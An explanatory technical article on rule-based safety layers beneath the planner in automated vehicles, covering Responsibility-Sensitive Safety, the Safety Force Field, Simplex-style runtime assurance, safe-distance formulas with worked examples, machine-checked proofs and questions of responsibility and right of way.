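# Rule-based safety layers beneath the planner in automated driving

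## What a rule envelope is and where it sits in a driving system

A rule envelope is a set of explicit mathematical conditions that limit which of an automated vehicle's intended actions may reach the steering and brakes. The vehicle's software tests these conditions many times a second. The envelope sits beneath the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed over the next few seconds. If the planner picks a manoeuvre that breaks a condition, the envelope blocks it or replaces it with a safer one. The two best-known designs are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, and the Safety Force Field (SFF), which the chip maker NVIDIA introduced publicly in 2019.

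### From sensors to brakes

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), the paper that introduced RSS, uses the classic division of a robot's work into sensing, planning and acting. Sensing turns camera, radar and laser data into a model of the surroundings, including the positions and speeds of other road users, the lanes and kerbs, and the state of traffic lights. Many systems add a prediction stage that estimates where everyone will go next. The planner uses this information to produce a command, which may be an acceleration for the next second or a short path (in one early Mobileye design, ten positions a tenth of a second apart). A controller then operates the steering, throttle and brakes to carry out the command. Control theory covers this last step well, so most of the debate about safety concerns the earlier stages.

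An end-to-end driving model merges these stages into a neural network trained to turn sensor data directly into a planned path or driving command. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the motive to the interfaces between modules, where a perception module can score well at detecting objects and still give the planner little that it can use. Early models such as PilotNet learned from human demonstrations to map a camera image to a steering command. An end-to-end model can also have plenty of internal structure. The later UniAD kept detection, tracking, mapping and prediction as recognisable parts, but its designers organised them all around the final plan.

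Both kinds of system output a path or a command, and a rule envelope can attach at that point. But the envelope also needs the positions and speeds of other road users, which a network that maps pixels to a path may not output.

### The job of the envelope

The planner handles questions such as whether to overtake a truck and whether the car will make its exit, and a rule envelope does not. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a layer that works with any driving software and prevents unacceptable actions. Mobileye's researchers likewise hold that RSS can sit on top of any way of driving, including a human's.

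Control engineers call the general device a safety filter. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, divides it into a monitor that evaluates each proposed command and an intervention that replaces a bad one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a function that takes the current state and the desired command, and returns an actual command that keeps the system safe while staying as close as possible to the desired one. The two commands should be identical most of the time.

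Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, the states in which nothing bad has happened yet, from the safe set, the smaller collection of states from which some available control can keep the system out of trouble forever. Their example is a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies the requirement "do not touch the wall", but it will crash, because it needs about 125 metres to stop at a hard braking rate of 8 metres per second squared. A useful envelope guards the boundary of the safe set, because at the boundary of the constraint set it is too late to brake.

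### Costs, traffic law and emergency braking

A planner usually ranks candidate paths by a cost function, a weighted sum of factors such as delay, discomfort and closeness to other cars. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) showed why adding crashes to this sum with a huge weight fails for a planner that learns by maximising its average reward. Suppose a crash has a penalty of *r* and happens with probability *p*, while every other outcome scores between −1 and 1. Crashes then lower the average by only *p* times *r*. In an invented example, the penalty is 100, and a pushy style of overtaking crashes once in ten thousand attempts but completes five more overtakes in every hundred, each worth one point. The crashes lower the average score by 0.01 per attempt and the extra overtakes raise it by 0.05, so the planner learns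 to be pushy.

Raising the crash penalty creates a different problem because it makes the reward noisier. To hold the crash rate down to *p*, the penalty *r* must be far larger than 1/*p*, so a target of one in a billion needs a penalty well above a billion. The variance of the reward then grows roughly as *p* times *r* squared, which is larger than *r*, and this noise makes it hard for the learner to detect small differences in comfort and progress. At that crash rate, the learner would also need about a billion attempts, on average, to encounter one crash.

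They moved the safety constraints outside the learning. The learned part outputs "desires": a target speed, a position in the lane, and for each nearby car whether to give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear. A conventional, non-learned optimiser then finds the best-scoring path among those that satisfy the hard constraints, so a gain in comfort can never justify a path that violates them. The weakness of the 2016 version was that its constraints kept the car away from the *predicted* paths of other vehicles, and predictions can be wrong. A year later, RSS replaced the prediction with a bound on how badly others may reasonably behave.

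Nistér and colleagues deliberately keep traffic law out of SFF and put it in a separate layer above, giving the example of a sign that reads "no U-turns on Thursdays between 4-6PM". If the collision check depended on reading that sign, a misread sign could switch the check off. But without traffic law, a car can drive into a junction, stop there, block all the crossing traffic and still satisfy every SFF condition. Mobileye wrote right of way into the definitions of RSS, but RSS doesn't model legal blame either. If another driver runs a red light and the automated car has a green one and enough time to stop, RSS requires the automated car to stop.

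Automatic emergency braking most resembles a rule envelope, since it also overrides whoever is driving, but it triggers on a different condition. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) explain in *Vision Zero* that these systems brake when the time to collision, meaning the gap divided by the closing speed, falls below a threshold of one to two seconds. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) follows one travelling at 9.99, the gap closes at one centimetre per second, so a system with a two-second threshold does not brake until the gap is two centimetres. A rule envelope is designed for the possibility that the car ahead brakes hard. A follower that takes half a second to react covers five metres in that time, so it needs about five metres of room even if both cars brake equally well.

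Emergency braking is still useful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which cars with collision warning and emergency braking had 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries. Designers set emergency braking to act late because a false alarm makes the car brake violently for no reason, perhaps with another vehicle close behind.

### Simplex: a simple controller that can take over

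The arrangement is older than self-driving cars and came out of a concern about factory control software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted a better production process, because the technician who wrote the control code had left and the last attempt to change it had stopped the production line. The standard protection, several computers running the same program and voting, did not help because the copies share the same bugs. It also makes upgrades difficult. If engineers upgrade a minority of the machines, the others outvote them, and if they upgrade the majority and the upgrade has a fault, the whole system fails.

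The Simplex architecture, proposed by Sha and colleagues, lets the controllers differ. A new, complicated controller runs the plant while a trusted safety controller stands by. The system monitors the state of the plant rather than comparing the controllers' outputs. Sha and colleagues divide states into operational states, mishaps (damage or injury) and the hazardous states between them, and leaving the operational region triggers the protection. They demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller must keep upright, and invited the audience to put arbitrary bugs into the control software while it ran. The new software could improve the balancing but not degrade it.

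*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with a sorting example that needs no control theory. A system has a slow sorting program that has been proved correct and a fast one that cannot be verified. The fast program runs first, but it can only rearrange the items, not add, delete or alter them. When it finishes, a quick check determines whether the list is in order. If the check fails or the time limit expires, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always a sorted list, however bad the fast program is.

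Nobody can check whether a steering command is correct in the way they can check a sorted list. Sha instead checks the state that the command would lead to, and rejects the command if the simple controller might not be able to recover from there. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for automated vehicles, uses the term "recovery region" for the states that pass this check. The Boeing 777 works on a related principle. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, its secondary one derives from the control laws of the older 747, and the aircraft should stay within the limits that the secondary controller can handle. In a car, the equivalent of the secondary controller is the fallback, the action or system that takes over when the software rejects the planner's choice. The simplest fallback is firm braking in lane.

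Hobbs and colleagues treat Simplex as one kind of runtime assurance, their term for any mechanism that checks and corrects an unverified controller during operation. In their opening example, the unverified controller is a human. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

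A rule envelope appeals to carmakers because they no longer have to prove the planner's safety by road testing alone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, in the RSS paper, estimate that showing a fatality rate of one in a billion hours by driving alone would take about a billion hours, or thirty billion miles, and that any change to the planning software would mean starting again. With an envelope, engineers can verify a small checker once and then change the planner above it as often as they like. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still bases its supervision of learned controllers on Simplex. But the checker must be correct and run in time, and *Physical AI* adds that its failures must be sufficiently independent of the planner's. If one blinded camera misleads both, engineers call this a common-cause failure. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that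 runtime assurance adds to confidence in the main controller but does not replace it.

### The boxed-in car

Whether an F-16 above a desert can recover from a given state depends only on physics and the aircraft's own controls, because the ground does not move. The same is true of a pendulum, but whether a car can recover also depends on what other people on the road do next.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. An automated vehicle (the ego vehicle) has no absolutely safe action when it is in the middle lane of a motorway with a car ahead, a car behind and one on each side. If it holds its lane and speed, the car on the left can swerve into it. If it brakes, the car behind may fail to brake and hit it. Accelerating takes it towards the car ahead, and steering takes it into a car alongside. A rule that kept the vehicle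 out of such positions would in effect forbid it to drive, because they arise on every highway with more than two lanes.

NVIDIA's researchers reach the same conclusion with a single lane, where the car ahead brakes and the car behind keeps accelerating. They also consider a weaker requirement, that the car be standing still before anyone hits it. This fails too, because other cars on a crowded highway could close in from all sides at any moment, so a car could meet the requirement only by never driving there at speed.

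So the promise in RSS is that the automated car may be involved in accidents but will never cause one, and the promise in SFF is that it will not contribute to an unsafe situation. If everybody on the road kept such a promise, collisions from bad driving decisions would stop. In RSS this follows almost by definition, because every accident has at least one responsible party, so if nobody is responsible there are no accidents.

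This guarantee is conditional, because the proof holds only while its assumptions do. *Vision Zero* lists some ways they can fail, including brake failure, software bugs and a sensing system that misses a car. The guarantee also depends heavily on how "cause" is defined. If the definition excuses the automated car too easily, the proof still holds and people still get hurt. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who proposed RSS, accept this and ask that whenever the model clears the car of blame, human common sense should clear it too, with doubtful cases counting against the car. That standard is sensible, but whether the model meets it is a judgement about people's intuitions, which no theorem can establish.

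### Permissiveness

Permissiveness measures how much normal driving an envelope still allows. An envelope that kept a car parked would almost never let it cause a crash, but would allow no driving. An envelope that never intervenes leaves the planner unrestricted but protects nobody. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same point about models of responsibility. A model under which the automated car is always at fault is sound but useless, and one under which it is never at fault is useful but unsound. Either is trivial to write, but it is hard to write a model that is both sound and useful.

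The following distance a rule envelope requires depends heavily on what it assumes about other road users. Suppose a car follows another at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), reacts in one second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the designers assume that the car ahead could stop instantly, the follower needs 30 metres for its reaction and 75 for braking, 105 in all. If they assume that the car ahead brakes no harder than the follower can, 30 metres is enough. Few drivers on a busy motorway leave 105 metres, and other cars soon move into a gap that size. Designers therefore choose a reasonable worst case, the most extreme behaviour the envelope will guard against, which is milder than what is physically possible.

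Under a fixed set of assumptions, no filter can safely allow more than the largest safe set, and a "least restrictive" filter aims to allow all of it. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes such a filter as passing every command through while a computed safety value stays above zero, and switching to the safest available control when the value reaches zero. Riding on that boundary would be unpleasant for passengers, and Nistér and colleagues concede that a car relying on the just-in-time constraint alone would not be comfortable. The planner should normally keep well inside the boundary, so that the envelope rarely acts.

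### From RSS to learned planners

Mobileye's researchers published RSS in 2017 and extended it to cars with human drivers in 2018. NVIDIA also dates the mathematics of SFF to 2017, but did not introduce it publicly until March 2019. Both designs require as input a list of surrounding road users with their positions and speeds, which the modular systems of the time already produced.

End-to-end models reached ordinary customers later. In early 2024 Tesla began releasing version 12 of its driver-assistance software, which the company described as a single end-to-end neural network for city streets. Guan and colleagues, reviewing research up to June 2026, still list runtime safety assurance among the open problems of end-to-end driving. Their review excludes proprietary systems whose makers had released too little technical detail to compare.

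## Safe distance and proper response in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

On a single lane, four parameters define the reasonable worst case in RSS. The response time, ρ, is the longest the rear car may take to start braking, and the maximum acceleration, *a*, is the most it may accelerate during that time. It must then brake at a rate of at least *b*, the minimum braking. The maximum braking, *B*, is the hardest braking by the car ahead that the rear car must be prepared for. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, which may differ between human and automated drivers and between dry and icy roads.

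### The following distance

Suppose the rear car is travelling at speed v₁ and the front car at v₂ when the front car brakes at *B* until it stops. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at rate a for the whole response time ρ, covering v₁ρ + ½aρ² and reaching a speed of v₁ + aρ. Then it brakes at *b*.

A car that brakes steadily averages half its initial speed on the way to a stop, so its braking distance is the square of that speed divided by twice the braking rate. For the rear car this is (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b), and for the front car v₂²/(2B). The front car's braking distance counts in the rear car's favour, because the rear car can use that stretch of road too. The minimum safe gap, from bumper to bumper, is therefore

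d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

or zero if the right-hand side is negative.

This compares the places where the two cars come to rest, but in principle they could touch before that. The proof in the RSS paper rules this out by assuming that *b* is smaller than *B*. Once the rear car is faster, it also loses speed more slowly than the front car, so it stays faster and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end, and if it is positive at both, the cars never touch. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, divides the same argument into four cases, according to which car is faster when, and calls the assumption about the two braking rates "crucial".

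### A worked example

Two cars are travelling one behind the other at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 12.9 metres during its response time, reaches 26.5 m/s and needs another 87.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 39.1 metres. The safe distance is the difference between the two cars' total stopping distances, about 61.6 metres.

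Most of this distance comes from the assumption that the car ahead brakes twice as hard as the car behind. If both braked at 8 metres per second squared, the distance would be 17.7 metres. The table shows how the distance changes with the other parameters when both cars travel at 25 metres per second and the car ahead brakes at 8.

| Case | Response time (s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Own braking (m/s²) | Safe distance (m) |
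|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 61.6 |
| Stronger own braking | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 32.3 |
| Slower response | 1.0 | 3 | 4 | 85.4 |
| Sample values quoted by Hasuo | 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 50.4 |

The extra half second of response time adds nearly 24 metres, although a car at this speed covers only 12.5 metres in half a second. The rest arises because the car accelerates for longer, and so starts braking from 28 metres per second instead of 26.5.

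Drivers often learn to leave a two-second gap, which at this speed is 50 metres. That is about 12 metres less than the worked example requires and almost exactly the distance for Hasuo's sample values. But a two-second gap grows in proportion to speed, while braking distances grow with the square of speed. With the parameters of the worked example, two cars at 15 metres per second need 27.8 metres, slightly less than the two-second gap of 30. At 35 metres per second they need about 108 metres, and the two-second gap is only 70. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, note more generally that such fixed rules of thumb, which driver-assistance systems commonly use, can be too conservative or too optimistic.

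### Oncoming cars and cars alongside

The formula breaks down if the front car is moving backwards. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car that stands still and then suddenly reverses towards a parking space, into the path of somebody who had kept a proper distance. Here each car needs its own room to respond and to stop, and the front car's braking distance adds to the total. The safe gap becomes

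d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2c) + v₂ρ + ½aρ² + (v₂ + aρ)²/(2b)

where both speeds now count as positive. The rate *c* applies to the car that is driving in the lane's proper direction. It can be lower than *b*, because the car going the wrong way ought to brake harder. For two cars that approach each other at 25 metres per second, with the parameters of the worked example and both braking at 4, the distance is 201 metres. If the car in its proper lane has to brake only at 3, it is 231.

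The reasoning for lateral distance is similar. Two cars are a safe lateral distance apart if both could accelerate towards each other for the response time, then cancel their sideways motion at a set lateral braking rate, and still leave a small margin μ between them. Suppose the lateral acceleration and braking limits are both 1 metre per second squared, the response time is 0.5 seconds and the margin is 10 centimetres. Two cars holding their lanes then need 0.6 metres between their sides. If one of them is changing lanes towards the other at 1 metre per second, they need 2.1 metres.

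The margin also allows for the fact that a moving car always wobbles a little in its lane, so its sideways speed is never exactly zero. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat this speed as zero if the car returns to its starting position in the lane before it leaves a band of width μ. This definition depends on where the car goes next, but Hasuo requires the condition of an RSS rule to be checkable from present values alone, so software has to estimate the sideways speed instead of measuring it directly.

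The RSS paper omits the proof of the lateral formula as straightforward, but the formula is slightly wrong in one case. If a car is moving away from its neighbour fast enough that it is still moving away after the response time, its lateral braking distance should be added to the space between them, but the published formula subtracts it. The required gap is therefore larger than necessary, which makes the rule more restrictive but no less safe.

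### When a situation is dangerous

In RSS, a situation is dangerous only while the longitudinal and lateral distances are both too short, because two vehicles can touch only if they are close both along the road and across it. A truck level with the ego vehicle in the next lane is therefore not a threat, and neither is a car 200 metres ahead in the same lane. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) uses this test unchanged.

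The car's required response then depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. At the last moment before the danger began, at least one distance was still safe. The original paper calls this moment the "blame time", and its final version, of October 2018, calls it the "danger threshold".

If the longitudinal distance was still safe, the cars were already in line and one came too close to the other, so the remedy is to brake. For the first ρ seconds, the rear car may do anything except accelerate at more than *a*. After that, it must brake at *b* or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. The front car may do anything except brake harder than *B*. If the cars were approaching head-on, both must brake.

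If the lateral distance was the last to become unsafe, the cars were already too close along the road, perhaps side by side, and at least one of them drifted across. Braking does little to separate cars that are side by side, so once the response time is over, both must stop moving sideways, slowing at the lateral braking rate. After that, each may move sideways only away from the other. A car that was holding its lane already complies.

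Suppose the ego vehicle is 20 metres behind a car in the next lane and both are doing 25 metres per second. The gap is far below the safe longitudinal distance of 61.6 metres, but the lateral distance is safe, so neither car needs to respond. If the other car then moves over until the lateral distance is also unsafe, the proper response is for that car to stop moving sideways, because the lateral distance became unsafe last. If it carries on and ends up in front, the ego vehicle could drive straight on until they collide and still have met its own duty under the rules described so far. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore add a clause on "minimal evasive effort", which requires the ego vehicle to brake as well, at a separately chosen rate, once the other car is in front of it.

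### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 of the RSS paper states that a car will never be responsible for an accident if it meets these conditions:

- It reacts to its surroundings in less than ρ.
- Along the road, it never accelerates by more than *a*, never brakes harder than *B* and never exceeds a set speed.
- Sideways, it never exceeds the lateral acceleration limit, and in places without lanes, such as car parks, it never changes its rate of turning faster than a set limit.
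- Whenever its situation with respect to any other road user is dangerous, it follows the proper response.

Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a car is responsible for an accident if it failed to respond properly at some point between the danger threshold and the crash.

The proof is by induction over time steps and, for simplicity, leaves out hidden road users and places without lanes. The car starts either in a situation that is not dangerous or at a complete stop. If the next step is not dangerous, no collision can happen in it, because the cars are still far enough apart in at least one direction. If the next step is dangerous, the car has responded properly since the last safe moment before it, so either there is no collision or somebody else is responsible for it. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the software never has to look ahead through the whole journey.

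On its own, the theorem is close to a tautology, since it defines responsibility as failing to respond properly and then assumes that the car never fails. The proof still has to show that the car always *can* respond properly, however many vehicles surround it. It would fail if a rule required the car to brake for one vehicle and speed up for another at the same time.

The RSS duties avoid this because they refer to the lane rather than the other car's position. Along the road, if the car ahead is too close, the ego vehicle must brake at *b* or harder. If the car behind is too close, the ego vehicle must brake no harder than *B*. It can do both as long as its own *b* does not exceed its own *B*. Sideways, a neighbour on the left rules out moving left and a neighbour on the right rules out moving right, and the ego vehicle can satisfy both limits by not drifting. The software can therefore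 check each neighbour separately and apply all the resulting limits together, without considering how the neighbours might act in combination.

Events further up the road affect the ego vehicle through the car directly ahead. If that car is driving properly, it will not have to brake harder than *B*, whatever happens in front of it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that braking both along and across the road always satisfies every RSS limit. But tyre grip is also limited, and Koopman and colleagues note that any grip a car uses to change direction is no longer available for stopping. Braking at 4 metres per second squared along the road and 1 across it requires a combined 4.1, which is easy on dry asphalt but may be impossible on ice. The proof holds only if the parameters already allow for the road surface.

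The October 2018 version shifts the emphasis from blame to collisions. A lemma shows that if all cars follow the basic proper response rules, no collisions occur, and a corollary extends this to roads where some vehicles cannot see each other. This result is stronger than Theorem 1, but one carmaker cannot achieve it alone, whereas Theorem 1 places requirements only on the car in question.

### When the follower has the better brakes

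Koopman and colleagues worked on a joint project to check and improve RSS, with funding from Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time. They confirmed the following-distance formula for ordinary cases. When they modelled the braking in more detail, they found cases the formula misses, in which the cars overlap partway through the manoeuvre.

With a response time of zero, a follower travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 10 metres per second squared needs 20 metres to stop. A leader travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs 37.5 metres, so the formula gives a required gap of zero. But the follower starts out 5 metres per second faster and gains 1.79 metres on the leader in the 5/7 of a second it takes to match the leader's speed. If the initial gap is one metre, the cars collide after about a quarter of a second at a closing speed of 3.3 metres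 per second. The formula misses this collision because it compares only the calculated stopping positions, which put the follower 18.5 metres behind the leader.

This does not contradict the original proof, which assumes that the follower brakes less hard than the leader. But the RSS paper also encourages designers to give automated cars a higher *b* than human drivers, because automated cars can brake more effectively. A designer who does so, and who also lowers *B* for a laden truck ahead, can violate the proof's assumption without noticing.

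The corrected condition adds a second distance. During the response time the follower gains (v₁ − v₂)ρ + ½(a + B)ρ² on the leader, and at the end of it the closing speed is

u = v₁ − v₂ + (a + B)ρ

From there until the speeds are equal, the follower gains a further u²/(2(b − B)). If *u* is positive and *b* is greater than *B*, the safe distance is the larger of the original *d* and the sum of these two gains. Otherwise, the original formula applies.

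Applied literally, the correction can require a much larger gap than necessary. Suppose the follower travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the leader travels at 5 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s², again with no response time. The leader stops within a second, and a gap of 54 metres is enough. The correction gives 156 metres because its equations let speeds become negative, so the two speeds match only after 12.5 seconds, long after both cars have stopped. An implementation should therefore use the second distance only if both cars are still moving when their speeds match, and keep the original formula otherwise.

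### Machine-checked proofs

Slips like this are a good reason to have a computer check the proofs. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) does this for the longitudinal rules with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The model has two cars and a controller that runs in an endless loop. While the gap is safe, each car may choose any acceleration within its limits. When the gap is unsafe, the cars must respond properly. The proof covers every possible sequence of choices. It relies on the fact that, after each round of the loop, the point where the rear car could stop is no further along the road than the point where the front car could stop.

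They proved this for cars driving in the same direction and for oncoming cars. They also proved that the distances are minimal, meaning that with any shorter initial gap, some permitted behaviour ends in a crash. Two cars that start exactly at the limit and meet the worst case therefore end up bumper to bumper. The proof for cars in the same direction assumes that *b* is smaller than *B*, so it does not address the problem that Koopman and colleagues found.

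Strauss and Mitsch left the lateral case open. Longitudinal driving divides into separate cases because a car has to stop before it can reverse, but a car can switch from drifting left to drifting right without pausing. Their simple motion model also omits tyre friction. With friction included, the equations would no longer have exact solutions, and the proof would need more advanced methods.

A proof about a model does not rule out bugs in the software, so they also translated the verified rules into Python. The translation provably preserves the safety result, assuming the computer's rounded arithmetic behaves like exact arithmetic. For controllers without a proof, they derived a monitor from the same model. In one simulated test, the rear car's faulty controller kept accelerating for one step after it should have started to respond. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, early enough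 that the proper response would have prevented the crash that followed.

Similar proofs exist outside RSS. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) describes how Rizaldi and Althoff used a theorem prover to check a formal definition of "safe distance" drawn from the German traffic code. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) contains a proof that a car on a single lane, with a fallback action always available, keeps a minimum distance from another car. The proof excludes starting positions from which a crash is unavoidable and accounts for the time since the controller last ran.

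Hasuo describes each RSS rule as a pair: a condition that the car can check now and a manoeuvre that is safe whenever the condition holds. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) expresses this in a program logic called dFHL. A dFHL statement means that if a condition holds at the start, a given manoeuvre will finish, reach a given goal and stay safe throughout. Ordinary RSS rules include no goal, so a car can satisfy them by braking to a stop in its lane.

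A car that has to pull over must cross one or more lanes and stop at a particular place, and it could obey every collision rule without ever getting there. Goal-aware RSS, which uses dFHL, divides such a task into stages and works backwards. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes the method for this case. The method starts with the final stop and derives the condition under which the last manoeuvre is guaranteed to succeed. That condition becomes part of the goal of the lane change before it, and so on back to the start. The car can then check a single condition before it sets off, and that condition ensures both safety and arrival. However, somebody has to derive a new rule for every type of scenario.

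*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends these proofs to intersections. In experiments, the resulting condition was safe without being overly conservative.

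## Responsibility, right of way and hidden road users

The guarantee in Theorem 1 depends on its definition of "responsible", which in RSS means having departed from the proper response after the situation became dangerous. Who was hurt does not affect responsibility, and the traffic code affects it only through the priority it gives one route over another.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as an interpretation of the duty of care, the principle in tort law (the law of compensation for harm) that people must take reasonable care when their actions could injure others. Courts decide what was reasonable case by case, after the event, whereas RSS defines it numerically in advance so that software can check it. Responsibility under RSS can differ from legal fault in either direction. A car that crosses a solid line to escape a collision breaks the law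 but can satisfy RSS, while a car that drives through a green light into a stalled vehicle obeys the signal but is still responsible under RSS. People can also be badly hurt even when a car follows all the RSS rules, for example if another driver swerves into it while it is boxed in.

### Right of way

A following distance makes sense only on a shared lane. Where two routes cross, RSS treats the car nearer to the crossing area as the one in front, and the distance between the cars is safe if any one of these conditions holds:

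- The car without priority can still stop before it enters the other route.
- The car in front could brake as hard as *B*, and the other car could still respond and stop behind it.
- The two cars cannot reach the same point at the same time, whatever they do within the usual limits.

Only the first condition includes priority, which lets a car on the main road pass a side road at normal speed while somebody waits at the stop sign. Traffic lights need no separate rule because a green light gives its route priority over a route with a red one.

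The second condition expresses the maxim that right of way is given, not taken. Suppose a car enters a junction, gets stuck behind a queue and is still there when its light turns red. The ego vehicle approaches on the crossing road at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) with a green light. With the parameters of the worked example for following distance, it needs about 42 metres to respond and stop. If it is further away than that, it must brake in time and is responsible if it hits the stuck car. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, reaches the same conclusion in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (2017) about a junction blocked by a driver who ran the red light. But if a driver runs the light when the ego vehicle is only 25 metres away, the ego vehicle cannot stop in time and that driver is responsible.

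The third condition covers slower cases, such as a car creeping over a stop line. Once the two cars could reach the same point at the same time, both must brake, regardless of which has priority.

These rules can put all the responsibility on the driver who had priority. In *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, Mobileye applies the model to crash types catalogued by the US road-safety regulator. The company accepts that most people would also blame the driver who ignored the right of way, but argues that the model only has to be strict with the automated car, which will therefore never insist on its priority.

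That defence fails when the automated car does not have priority. Suppose it pulls out of a side road 45 metres in front of a driver who is travelling at 15 metres per second and looking at a phone. The distance is safe under RSS, so the automated car may drive on, and the other driver is solely responsible for a crash unless the automated car could have avoided it. Many people would partly blame the car that pulled out. Mobileye wants its cars to be able to merge like this because in dense traffic they might otherwise never get out of the side road. But this verdict is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that RSS never clears the automated car where human judgement would blame it.

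### Cut-ins and swerves

Responsibility for a cut-in depends on the gap when the car moves across. In the worked example, the safe distance for two cars at 25 metres per second was 61.6 metres. If a car changes lanes and leaves 62 metres, the driver behind is responsible for any rear-end crash that follows, but if it leaves only 60, the car that changed lanes is responsible. The driver changing lanes cannot see how quickly the driver behind will react or how hard they will brake, so this threshold is usable only if everyone works from the same agreed parameters.

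The driver behind still has duties after an unsafe cut-in. The October 2018 version of RSS widens "minimal evasive effort" into a general rule that a car must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. The car assumes that the offender will keep its current acceleration, whether positive, negative or zero, and that an offender who is braking will stay still after stopping. It then looks for a manoeuvre that avoids the collision and ends with both cars out of danger. The manoeuvre must stay within the car's acceleration limits and, when it starts, respect the proper response towards everybody else nearby. If such a manoeuvre exists and the car does not take it, the car becomes responsible as well. Mobileye accepts that one crash can have several responsible parties.

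Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) gives the example of a car that swerves into the next lane and reveals an object that the car behind is too close to stop for. If the next lane is free, the car behind must swerve too. If another car is alongside, it must stay in its lane and brake, even though it will hit the object.

Shashua defends this strictness by arguing that software cannot judge which crash would be worse, since the car that looks like the milder target may have a baby in the back seat. This is a good reason not to choose between two occupied cars. But the rule as he states it also forbids scraping an empty parked car to spare a cyclist, and his argument is a poor reason for that. He mentions an alternative, "blame transitivity", under which whoever started the chain of events would be responsible for all of it. Mobileye left it out but says it could be added if society wanted it.

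### What the car cannot see

All these rules assume that the software has detected the other road user. In RSS, the exposure time is the first moment when nothing blocks the line of sight, and the ordinary rules apply from then on. Before that, a car may already be in a dangerous situation that its software cannot detect.

If a car assumed the worst possible vehicle in every hidden spot, it could never pull out of a side road beside a tall building. However much of the main road it could see, an imagined car just out of view could be going fast enough to hit it. RSS therefore lets the ego vehicle assume that hidden road users move within set speed limits, which can depend on the place and on who has priority. With 60 metres of visible road and the same parameters as before, the ego vehicle may pull out if it can assume that hidden cars are doing no more than about 18 metres per second (65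 km/h), since a car at that speed needs 57 metres to respond and stop. If a driver then appears at 100 km/h, the situation counts as unreasonable under RSS, and the ego vehicle is not considered to have pulled out recklessly. Cars must also avoid surprising people who cannot see them.

A hidden obstacle can also be straight ahead. Suppose the ego vehicle follows a van at a safe distance, and the van swerves at the last moment around a stationary car. To be ready for this, the follower would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were stationary, which would require a longer gap than most motorway drivers leave. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore let the follower assume that the van is driving properly towards whatever is in front of it.

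If the follower hits the stationary car and the van is not involved in the crash, RSS may hold nobody responsible, because the follower was entitled to its assumption. An accident is therefore certain to have a responsible party only when all road users can see one another. The collective guarantee, that nobody collides if everyone follows the rules, still holds.

### The child behind the parked car

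Pedestrians are harder to handle than vehicles because they can change direction quickly. RSS gives them priority on residential streets. It assumes that a person takes half a second to respond and speeds up or slows down at 2 metres per second squared, so a standing pedestrian needs a clear radius of about 50 centimetres. For a child running at 10 km/h, Mobileye gives a distance of roughly 15 metres, but this looks like an arithmetical error, since the same parameters produce about 5 metres.

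Mobileye's conclusion holds either way for a car passing within a few metres of parked vehicles. A child who runs out from between them may become visible only when the car is 0.3 metres short of the child's path. To be sure of stopping in that distance, the car would have to drive at less than 1 metre per second, slower than walking pace, along every row of parked cars.

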